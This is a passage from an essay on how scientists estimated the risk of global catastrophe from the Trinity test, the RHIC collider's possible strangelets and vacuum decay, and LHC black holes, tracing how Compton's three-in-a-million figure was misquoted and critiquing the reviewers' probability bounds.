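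Compton's silence is weaker evidence than Kent suggests. Compton died in March 1962, only three years after the article appeared. Kent notes that the article caused no controversy, and the public quarrel began only when Dudley cited the figure in 1975. So nobody seems to have pressed Compton about it while he was alive, and many people don't bother to correct careless articles about themselves. Still, this article made a serious claim about him, and it is a little more likely than not that he gave Buck the number or something close to it.

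Bethe's objections and the absence of any probability in LA-602 are strong evidence against the claim that a calculation gave a chance of slightly under three in a million. They are only weak evidence against Compton having had three in a million as his limit, because he could have chosen a limit without calculating anything. At most, the evidence supports that in the late 1950s Compton recalled, or worked out in hindsight, how small a chance of catastrophe he would have accepted.

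Even as a limit on acceptable risk, the three-in-a-million figure was Compton's alone. In 1942 he was Oppenheimer's superior, and his refusal to proceed could have mattered a great deal. By 1945 Groves commanded the project and Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the bomb. There is no sign that either of them had agreed to stop at that level of risk, or had heard of the figure.

### How risky the test had seemed to others

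The best evidence of how the physicists felt at the time is Teller's letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945, quoted on Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy. Teller rated the first test as riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be. He assured Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, because it would concentrate energy no more than an atomic bomb did. He wrote that the danger lay "in human behavior".

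Teller gave no number, and his comparison would hold whether he put the risk of the first test at one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Even allowing for his wish to defend the hydrogen bomb, the letter shows that Teller, who first raised the fear, did not describe the first test as free of all risk, whereas Bethe later did.

Daniel Ellsberg, the former American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, took a much darker view than Bethe's in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). The blog post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (Future and Cosmos, 2018) quotes the main passages. Ellsberg complains that nearly every account describes the problem "incorrectly, as having been proven to be a non-problem" well before the test. His main source is David Hawkins, the philosopher who wrote the project's official history of Los Alamos. Hawkins told him that before the explosions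 of 1945 the scientists had never confirmed by theoretical calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. Even if they had, he added, the experimenters among them would have known that the calculation might contain an error or leave something out.

That history, which Hawkins completed in 1947, credited "science and common sense" with ruling out ignition. This can be reconciled with his remark to Ellsberg, which concerned what the scientists had shown before July 1945, because by 1947 he could draw on LA-602. He does contradict Bethe, who maintained that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Bethe had done some of the calculations and Hawkins had not, but Hawkins had interviewed or worked beside many of the people involved and had less of a stake in having been right.

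Ellsberg and Bethe also disagree about Fermi. Ellsberg reports that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. According to a source Ellsberg cites, Fermi said before the test that ignition would be a miracle, then added, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent." Bethe recalled that Fermi never believed in the danger and took bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension. A 10% chance would be more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The remark sounds like a joke, and Ellsberg got it second-hand, so it is poor evidence that Fermi thought the chance was that high. It may still reflect a real doubt about whether theorists could declare anything impossible.

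According to a reader of Restricted Data who summarised Ellsberg's chapter, the theorists had supposedly brought the odds down to three in a million, while the experimenters thought an error or omission could make the real odds significantly higher. The three-in-a-million figure seems to rest on Buck alone, but the experimenters' concern does not depend on her, because a mistake in the calculation would have been dangerous whatever probability the theorists had in mind.

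Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival, makes a similar point in *The Precipice* (2020). He notes that the Berkeley group made two major calculations about fusion in the summer of 1942, and that they were right about the air but wrong about the other. Ord thinks this record was far too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the chance of disaster was one half. His argument is about how far people should have trusted the calculation, so it does not depend on the number Buck published.

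### How the number changed

Readers could find both a limit and an estimate in Buck's article, but later writers mostly repeated the estimate. In 1975 Dudley cited the figure as the probability the physicists had calculated, and Bethe attacked that version.

In 2015 Horgan published his old interview with Bethe and added a note on Buck's article. He wrote that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds to be "slightly less" than one in three million. One in three million is nine times smaller than Buck's three in one million. Horgan also has Compton doing the calculation himself, and approving the test rather than deciding whether to go on with the project.

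Later news reports seem to have repeated the note. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a stored copy of a May 2025 *Guardian* report, contains almost the same sentence, including "slightly less" and one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* then cited *The Guardian* and repeated the figure.

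Both news stories concerned a proposal by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), gets the number wrong in the other direction. It mentions an "apocryphal story" in which Compton and his colleagues estimated the probability of ignition to be less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure.

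| Source | Figure | Compared with Buck | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | 3 in 1,000,000 | – | Compton's limit, with an estimate "slightly less" |
| Horgan, News Sniffer and PC Gamer | 1 in 3,000,000 | 9 times smaller | the odds Compton worked out before approving the test |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | 10 times larger | a ceiling on the risk, estimated by Compton and others |

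The largest and smallest versions of the figure differ by a factor of 90, and both appeared in the spring of 2025, in the paper and in press reports about its authors' proposal. Engels and colleagues named the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, after the story. The constant estimates a risk, but the only part of the story that may really come from Compton is the limit at which he would have stopped.

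## How did reviewers judge the danger from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider?

The Los Alamos physicists left no estimate of the probability of igniting the air. The physicists who reviewed RHIC half a century later published several upper bounds on the probability that it would destroy the Earth, then retracted their initial claims about those bounds.

### From a letter to a review

In March 1999 *Scientific American* described the plans for RHIC in an article called "A Little Big Bang". The article alarmed several readers, and the magazine printed two of their letters in July. Smith's *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a message to a physics mailing list, reproduces the exchange. Walter Wagner, who later went to court over colliders, asked whether RHIC might create a miniature black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and swallow it. He had calculated that the collider's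 energy was too low for this, but he said he might be wrong.

Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recalled in a talk that the editors had telephoned him to ask for a rebuttal, according to Discover's *World Science Festival*. He dismissed the concern about black holes but raised a possibility that neither reader had mentioned, that RHIC might produce strangelets. He wrote that one might worry about a strangelet growing like "ice-9", the fictional substance that freezes any water it touches. He thought this implausible, because strangelets would start out very small and were "not aggressive".

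Wilczek's main reassurance was that cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than RHIC's nuclei have, so any possible disaster would already have happened. This argument is weak for strangelets, because cosmic rays hitting the air collide with nitrogen and oxygen, and such light nuclei are unlikely to make strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues, a panel that included Wilczek, acknowledged this in a footnote a few months later and based their argument on cosmic rays hitting the Moon instead.

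On 18 July the *Sunday Times* reported that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate whether the project could go disastrously wrong. According to Physics World's *newspaper heightens collider fears*, the laboratory then received emails, calls and letters from all over the world. Park (1999) corrected the newspaper in *What's New*, a newsletter on physics and politics, writing that the laboratory's director, John Marburger, had asked for "a white paper explaining why it's not a worry". The panel quotes a milder request, for a single report on the arguments that address the safety of each scenario. Either way, Marburger seems to have expected reassurance. Technicians had begun commissioning the collider on 24 June, before the panel existed, and Brookhaven published the panel's report on 6 October.

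Physicists had worried about a similar disaster before, with much less publicity. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) recalls that in the 1970s some of them wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might compress nuclei into a denser and more stable form of matter that would absorb everything around it. A committee met behind closed doors and wrote a one-page summary of its conclusions in May 1979, about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office had no record of it.

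### Black holes and vacuum decay

The panel spent little time on black holes. Newspapers had stressed RHIC's total energy, which would be higher than that of any earlier accelerator. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that by that measure, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous. Whether a black hole forms depends on how tightly the energy is concentrated. They calculated that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest volume they could justify, its gravity would be only about 10⁻²² as strong as a black hole needs.

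Vacuum decay is harder to rule out by theory. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. A violent enough collision might shift a tiny region into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread outward at the speed of light. Nobody knows the laws of physics at high energies well enough to be certain this cannot happen.

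Piet Hut and Martin Rees introduced the cosmic-ray argument to deal with this problem in 1983. They estimated how many cosmic rays have collided with one another in our past light cone, the part of the universe's history from which light has had time to reach us. If any of those collisions had triggered vacuum decay, it would have reached us too. For iron nuclei colliding at RHIC's energy or above, the number is about 10⁴⁷. The Brookhaven panel expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the bound on the chance of disaster is

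2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Counting only collisions between two such nuclei weakens the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Jaffe and colleagues thought RHIC would be safe even if the estimated abundance of gold were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so the more quarks a lump of matter contains, the higher the energies some of them must have. If some of the quarks turn into strange quarks, they can fill low-energy states that are still empty. Strange quarks are heavier, so making them takes energy, but Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the change might save more energy than it uses. Strange matter, which contains all three kinds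 of quark, would then be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would still survive because many of their quarks would have to become strange quarks at the same moment.

Kent lists five conditions that must all hold before a strangelet from RHIC could destroy the Earth:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable, over a range of sizes.
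3. Gold collisions at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to do harm.
4. A strangelet survives the collisions that bring it to rest in the surrounding matter.
5. It fuses with one nucleus after another, and the larger strangelets stay negative, until it has consumed the planet.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather electrons and behave like an odd, heavy atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that once the strangelet reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be too heavy for solid rock to support and would fall to the Earth's centre. The planet would eventually become a lump about 100 metres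 in radius.

The theoretical case focuses on the first three conditions. On stability, Jaffe and colleagues noted that nobody had found strange matter, despite searching the sky and looking on Earth for atoms with abnormally heavy nuclei. In models of the strong force, which binds quarks together, strange matter is stable only if one parameter is below the values physicists usually favour. The panel called stability unlikely but not impossible.

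A negative charge is even less likely. A lump with equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be neutral, but strange quarks are heavier, so a lump should contain fewer of them and be positively charged. A stronger force between the quarks could raise the share of strange quarks and make the charge negative, but it would also push the lump apart. Both arguments come from the same approximate models, so an error in them could weaken both.

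A collider could only make very small strangelets, and surface effects make small lumps less stable, as they do with light nuclei. Strangelets are also fragile, so they would be unlikely to form in the fireball of a collision. Theory suggested that the chance of producing one was lower at RHIC than at less energetic machines, where the debris contains more of the original nuclear matter. Experimenters had already searched for strangelets at one of those machines, Brookhaven's older Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS). *Search for Charged Strange Quark Matter* reports that they found none, and gives an upper limit of about 3 strangelets per 100 million near head-on collisions.

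Kent agrees that physicists generally find these arguments convincing. If the first three conditions held, he adds, the last two would be plausible too, so the theoretical case depends on at least one of the first three being false. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory alone was enough to exclude the danger, but preferred to have evidence from nature too.

### What the Moon's survival shows

The Moon has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays, which include iron nuclei, and its soil contains iron, so iron has been striking iron there for about 5 billion years. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest iron content measured at six Apollo landing sites and calculated that about 10²⁸ such collisions have occurred with at least the energy of the AGS. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions are a tiny fraction of that.

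The comparison is complicated because RHIC fires two beams at each other with equal energy, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so most of the products move fast, and a fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. The panel modelled how many strangelets would be slow enough to survive. Its most pessimistic version reduced the Moon's effective number of collisions by a factor of a million compared with RHIC's.

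A further choice was which lunar collisions to count. The panel thought iron a good substitute for gold and low energies more dangerous than high ones, which would allow it to count nearly everything. A sceptic might count only collisions at RHIC's energy, or only those in which the incoming nucleus was about as heavy as gold. Suppose only iron collisions at RHIC's energy count. About 2 × 10²² have occurred on the Moon, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ after the reduction. The panel asked what probability per collision would have produced one surviving strangelet on the Moon so far:

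1 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, for ten years of running. The table shows the results for each choice in the October 1999 report and its revision.

| Lunar collisions that count | Effective number | Original bound | Revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy or above | 10²² | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
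| Iron on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy or above | 10¹⁷ | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10¹¹ | none | none |

The panel's revised bounds replace its earlier ones. They are ten times tighter because the panel allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon.

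The last row resembles RHIC most closely, but it gives no bound. The Moon has had about as many effective collisions of this kind as RHIC would produce in ten years, so its survival is compatible with a near certainty of disaster at RHIC. Gold-on-gold collisions would match RHIC even better, but they are rarer on the Moon and give no bound either. If strangelets could form only in gold-on-gold collisions, none of the lunar bounds would hold. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent complained that the panel noted the gold-on-gold problem in its analysis but left it out of its summary.

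### Supernovas as a test

Dar and colleagues, who worked mostly at CERN, assumed the worst case, in which strangelets emerge only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Every strangelet would then survive at RHIC but none would survive on the Moon, so they looked instead at interstellar space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on, as nuclei do at RHIC. A strangelet made in such a collision would be slow and would drift in the gas until the gas collapsed into a star. It would then consume the star, releasing about a hundred times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova.

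They counted only nuclei as heavy as lead or gold with energies at or above RHIC's. Let *p* be the probability that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet.

- Over 10 billion years, collisions in space would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre.
- A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets on average.
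- A galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If strangelets destroyed the affected ones over 10 billion years, there would be 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* extra explosions a year.
- Astronomers see no more than about five supernovas per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could account for at most half of them, or 0.0025 a year.

The chance of disaster per collision, *p*, is therefore below 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total chance is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

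A strangelet might instead consume a star too slowly to look like a supernova. Dar and colleagues considered this case because a slow process could still destroy the Earth before the Sun engulfs it. Consuming a star would take roughly a hundred times as long as consuming a planet, so they looked for the extra light that slowly dying stars would add to a galaxy. This gave a bound of 2 in a million, a hundred times weaker than the supernova bound.

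Dar and colleagues' method works much less well for the LHC, which would also collide heavy nuclei. Cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises, and the LHC's beams would carry about 30 times the energy of RHIC's. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, which would raise their bound on the risk from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. They advised improving the argument before those experiments began, for example by counting iron collisions, which would tighten the bound by about eleven orders of magnitude.

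### "A comfortable margin of error"

The panel's October report described the lunar bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would offer the public a 1 in 10,000 bound on destroying the Earth as reassurance, and the panel then removed the phrase. Apart from the question of how small a bound would need to be, the phrase also seems to have rested on a mistake in probability.

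Kent offered a guess about the mistake in a note he added to his paper in 2015. If strangelets appear at random, and the expected number is *m*, the chance that none appears is e⁻ᵐ, where e is about 2.718. In the October report's calculation for iron at RHIC's energy, the Moon had in effect run the RHIC experiment 10,000 times over. Suppose first that RHIC was almost sure to make a dangerous strangelet, with an expected number of one. The Moon should then have made 10,000, and its chance of surviving would be

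e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which is zero for any practical purpose. The Moon is still there, so disaster at RHIC was not almost certain.

But nobody had claimed that it was. The public wanted to know whether there was a small chance of disaster. Suppose the chance was 1 in 10,000 for the ten-year run. The expected number on the Moon is then

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,

and the chance that the Moon survives is

e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

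If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would therefore still have a 37% chance of being intact, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of events that would have destroyed the Moon must be about three, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. The bound would then be 3 in 10,000. The revised figures work the same way, so each would also be about three times weaker at 95% confidence.

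Kent could only guess at the panel's reasoning, but another passage in the October report supports him. The panel wrote that the limit of Dar and colleagues was "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". That was the value at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, so the panel was measuring its safety margins from a point where catastrophe was probable.

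The correction had less effect than the original claim. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the experiments partly because of the October report. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to publicise the correction. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report.

### How the bounds could fail

The revised paper acknowledged a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet might last the roughly ten-millionth of a second it needs to stop in matter at RHIC, but decay long before a cloud of gas could form a star. Such a strangelet would be dangerous on Earth even though those made in space were harmless. The panel thanked Kent and a W. Wagner for correspondence on this point. Wagner was presumably the man whose letter had started the affair.

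The lunar argument also covers short-lived strangelets, because one made on the Moon would have as much time to react as one made at RHIC. Both arguments would fail only if strangelets were short-lived and also appeared only under conditions that the Moon does not reproduce. The panel thought this combination highly contrived, but conceded that it left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

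Kent, writing as a devil's advocate, looked for other gaps. Strangelets in space would mostly react with hydrogen, which might turn them into something harmless, while heavier nuclei on Earth would not. The recoil from such reactions might also speed them up until they broke apart. He questioned whether a strangelet would survive collisions below a tenth of the speed of light, an assumption on which the supernova bound depends strongly. He also found that positive strangelets might start a runaway reaction in the Sun's interior, where gravity would press nuclei against them despite the repulsion. A strangelet would be unlikely to get there unless people carried it, for instance in a spacecraft built with reused detector parts.

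None of this makes a disaster more likely. But a bound of 2 in 100 million can be taken literally only if the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong in a way that understates the danger is also no more than about 2 in 100 million. Neither group tried to show that.

### The bias of survivors

The Moon and supernova arguments both rely on the absence of past disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, examined how far the observer selection effect undermines such arguments. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years, anyone alive would still look back on an unbroken record of survival. This seriously weakens the argument of Hut and Rees, and probably affects the Moon argument too. Dar and colleagues estimated that strange matter would release several MeV for each proton or neutron it absorbed. If a strangelet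 had consumed the Moon quickly, the Earth would have received more energy than the Sun sends it in 100 million years, and no one would be alive to observe it. The supernova argument avoids the problem, because a distant star exploding does not prevent people from existing here.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias by using only objects whose destruction would have left us alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Very old stars and planets around other stars are also intact, and stars would be more likely than planets to capture a strangelet or a black hole.

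Vacuum decay would reach us at the same moment as the light that might have warned us, so Tegmark and Bostrom needed a different method to estimate its rate. They used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were destroyed at a constant rate, with an average interval of τ, the chance that a region lasts for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ is short, almost all planets with observers must have formed early, because few regions would have lasted long enough for later ones. The Earth is not especially early compared with astronomers' estimates of when habitable planets formed. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that an interval below 2.5 billion years would make a planet that formed as late as the Earth less than 5% likely, and an interval below 1.1 billion years would make it less than 0.1% likely. They concluded that such catastrophes occur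 less than once in a billion years.

They then combined this with Jaffe and colleagues' claim that nature triggers any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. That put the risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year, which they called reassuringly small.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument contained a fundamental error. Suppose houses in a town burn down at a constant rate. A house built in 1900 is then as likely to last its first fifty years as one built in 1950, so we cannot infer the rate of fires from the construction date of a house that has stood for fifty years. Kent argued that the same is true of planets if disasters can only strike them after they form. A strangelet that arrived before the solar system existed, for example, would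 not have stayed to destroy the Earth later.

His objection is right for strangelets, black holes and asteroids. It seems weaker for vacuum decay, because a region whose vacuum has decayed could never form a planet, so the whole time since the Big Bang counts. Vacuum decay is also the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the date of the Earth's formation. The step to an annual bound of one in a trillion is less secure. Kent noted that under the panel's most conservative assumptions, natural disasters would be only about ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, which would weaken the bound to one in 10 billion.

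### What RHIC's collisions showed

RHIC began its experiments in 2000. Later that year the Danish physicist Jes Madsen added another theoretical argument against dangerous strangelets. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, Madsen argued that small strangelets would be extremely unstable, large ones would be very hard to make in a fireball, and those in between would have a positive charge. Wong thought this should remove any remaining doubt, but the argument was new theory and relied on the same kind of knowledge as the arguments people had doubted.

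Tang's *Strangelet search at RHIC* describes how the team running STAR, one of the collider's detectors, looked for strangelets directly. Magnets beside the collision point bend the paths of ordinary charged fragments away from the beam line. A strangelet is heavy for its charge, so it would travel almost straight and deposit a large amount of energy in an instrument placed in its path. The team sampled 100 million gold collisions in the first such search at RHIC's energies. Physicists have not announced finding a strangelet in this search or any other.

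The result supports the theoretical claim that such collisions do not readily make strangelets, and it does so without any assumptions about cosmic rays. But it is a weak bound on the danger, because seeing no strangelets in 100 million collisions, even with a perfect detector, excludes only probabilities above about 3 in 100 million per collision. The lunar bound of 1 in 100,000 for the whole run already required a probability per collision about 600 million times smaller.

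RHIC completed its last run on 6 February 2026. WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026) reports that it had produced more than 300 trillion collisions since 2000. That total apparently includes collisions between protons, so it is a poor measure of how far RHIC exceeded the 200 billion gold collisions the reviewers had assumed.

Brookhaven is turning the machine into the Electron-Ion Collider, which will collide electrons with protons and nuclei. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *EIC*, workers began removing equipment from the tunnel on 13 April 2026. OKdiario's *Nace el primer colisionador de partículas nativo de IA del mundo* reports that they will remove, reuse or relocate about 6,500 main parts over some six years.

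## How did reviewers judge the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider?

The RHIC reviewers had quickly dismissed the danger of black holes, and in 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could make black holes under certain assumptions, as the law professor Eric Johnson describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017). One of the theorists, Steven Giddings, later co-wrote the main study of whether such black holes would be dangerous.

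### How extra dimensions strengthen gravity

In ordinary space, halving the distance between two masses makes the gravity between them four times as strong. Some theorists had suggested that space has extra dimensions, too small for anyone to have noticed, and that only gravity spreads into them. Two masses closer together than the size of these dimensions would then attract each other much more strongly. With two extra dimensions, halving such a distance would make gravity sixteen times as strong. Particles could then form a black hole at a few TeV (trillion electronvolts), about a million billion times less energy than in ordinary space. The LHC's designers planned collisions of 14 TeV, and the highest predictions were about one black hole per second.

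Ellis and colleagues note that each proton collision at the LHC releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes. If there are no extra dimensions, the LHC cannot make a black hole. The danger therefore depended on speculative theories with extra dimensions, which physicists could not simply dismiss because they hoped the LHC would test them.

### The reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN first consulted a panel of outside experts, the LHC Safety Study Group, which reported in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. The panel calculated that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole that might break up protons, would destroy about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. On black holes, according to Johnson, the panel relied on Hawking radiation, which should make them evaporate almost at once. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black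 hole evaporation questioned whether black holes always evaporate, and CERN commissioned new work.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group, five physicists whom CERN's management convened in 2007, wrote the second review. The group concluded that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, for the same reasons that RHIC was less likely to make them than earlier machines. On black holes, it relied on a much longer study, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, was a member of the group, so he helped to review his own work. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and was expecting a visiting post at CERN. A committee of 20 outside scientists later endorsed the group's report.

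Johnson suspects that CERN's physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. He cites John Ellis, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument. Ellis still thought the community had a right to see the argument. For neutral black holes, however, its simple form fails, and Giddings and Mangano needed a long calculation to repair it. Their ties to CERN are a reason to check their work carefully, but do not show that it is wrong.

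### Evaporation

Quantum theory predicts that pairs of particles form at the edge of a black hole. One of each pair falls in and the other escapes, so the black hole loses energy. The smaller the black hole, the faster it loses energy. One made at the LHC should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds, during which light crosses only a tiny fraction of a proton's width. Nobody has detected the escaping particles, because no experiment has been sensitive enough.

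A more general argument that such black holes would decay does not depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved property that the quarks lacked, so it can turn back into ordinary particles. According to Giddings and Mangano, the only uncertainty was how long this would take, and they knew of nothing that would make it slow.

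William Unruh, one of the physicists whose work had raised doubts about Hawking radiation, still considered the effect "almost certainly right". He called Hawking's derivation nonsense because it uses the theory where physicists know it fails. His confidence in the effect came from laboratory analogues, such as fluids in which sound cannot escape from a fast-flowing region.

Ellis and colleagues still begin with Hawking radiation, so Johnson goes too far in writing that CERN stopped relying on it after 2004. But Giddings and Mangano also examined what would happen if black holes did not evaporate at all.

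### Electric charge

A black hole at the LHC would form from quarks or other particles inside the protons and would usually start with an electric charge. Charged objects lose energy at a well-understood rate as they pass through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop one well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun without destroying either.

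An observer selection effect could weaken this argument, and the argument fails if a black hole loses its charge. The intense electric field around such a small object should create pairs of particles, and one particle in each pair helps cancel the charge. This process, called the Schwinger mechanism, follows from much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. A black hole could therefore be both stable and neutral only if the Schwinger mechanism worked and Hawking radiation did not. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly exclude it, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's edge, while Hawking radiation depends on the edge itself.

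### Why the Earth cannot stop a neutral black hole

A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, so its speed becomes important, as a strangelet's did on the Moon. A cosmic ray would pass on its momentum to any black hole it made. For a black hole of 14 TeV, the ratio of its total energy to its rest energy would be at least

14,000 GeV ÷ (2 × 0.94 GeV) ≈ 7,500,

where 0.94 GeV is the rest energy of a proton. Such a black hole travels only about one part in 100 million slower than light.

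A black hole made at the LHC could be moving slowly, like a strangelet made at RHIC. Most would exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second, because the two colliding quarks seldom carry equal shares of their protons' energy. But a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays therefore does not rule out danger from the collider.

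What matters for stopping a fast black hole is how much matter lies in its path. The Earth has an average density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre and a diameter of 1.27 × 10⁹ centimetres, so a black hole crossing it meets

5.5 × 1.27 × 10⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁹ grams per square centimetre.

Giddings and Mangano calculated that, with two extra dimensions, stopping a neutral black hole of 14 TeV could take up to 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre, nearly a million times as much. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the Sun's mass packed into a ball the size of the Earth. A path through the centre of one with the Sun's mass contains 1.3 × 10¹⁶ grams per square centimetre, twice that maximum.

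### Growth in the Earth and in white dwarfs

A newly trapped black hole would be far smaller than an atom. At first it could swallow a nucleus only by passing close enough for its gravity to overcome the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. As it grew, surrounding matter would begin to flow into it. Its growth would slow sharply once its reach exceeded the size of the extra dimensions, because gravity has its ordinary weak strength beyond that distance. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they must be, so the earlier this slowdown would come.

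Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest plausible rate in a star. The table gives the resulting growth times. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller followed a similar rule in LA-602, where they exaggerated every danger.

| Extra dimensions | Time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a white dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| One, sharply curved | about 300,000 years | under 5 million years |
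| Two | tens of thousands to about a million years | a few thousand years at most |
| Three | 6 to more than 80 billion years | about 80 million years at most |
| Four or more | hundreds of billions of years | not established, as the star may not stop the heaviest black holes |

With three or more extra dimensions, the Sun would die before a black hole harmed the Earth. One or two extra dimensions would be dangerous, and Giddings and Mangano relied on evidence from white dwarfs for these cases. They assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are all iron nuclei, which is the least favourable case for their argument because each nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Even so, a white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

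They also needed stars with weak enough magnetic fields, because a strong field makes a cosmic ray radiate away much of its energy before it lands. They listed eight heavy white dwarfs that qualified, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. If the LHC could make black holes that would consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, these stars should have disappeared long ago. Like the supernova argument about strangelets, this one avoids the observer selection effect.

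The arguments from the Earth and from white dwarfs both depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), black holes would grow too slowly inside the Earth to matter. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, white dwarfs would not have survived. Together the arguments cover every possible distance, and they overlap enough that one limit would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten to leave a gap.

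Neutron stars are even denser and could stop almost any black hole, but their magnetic fields are much stronger. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered black holes made by neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect, and black holes made when cosmic rays strike a companion star.

### Plaga's objection

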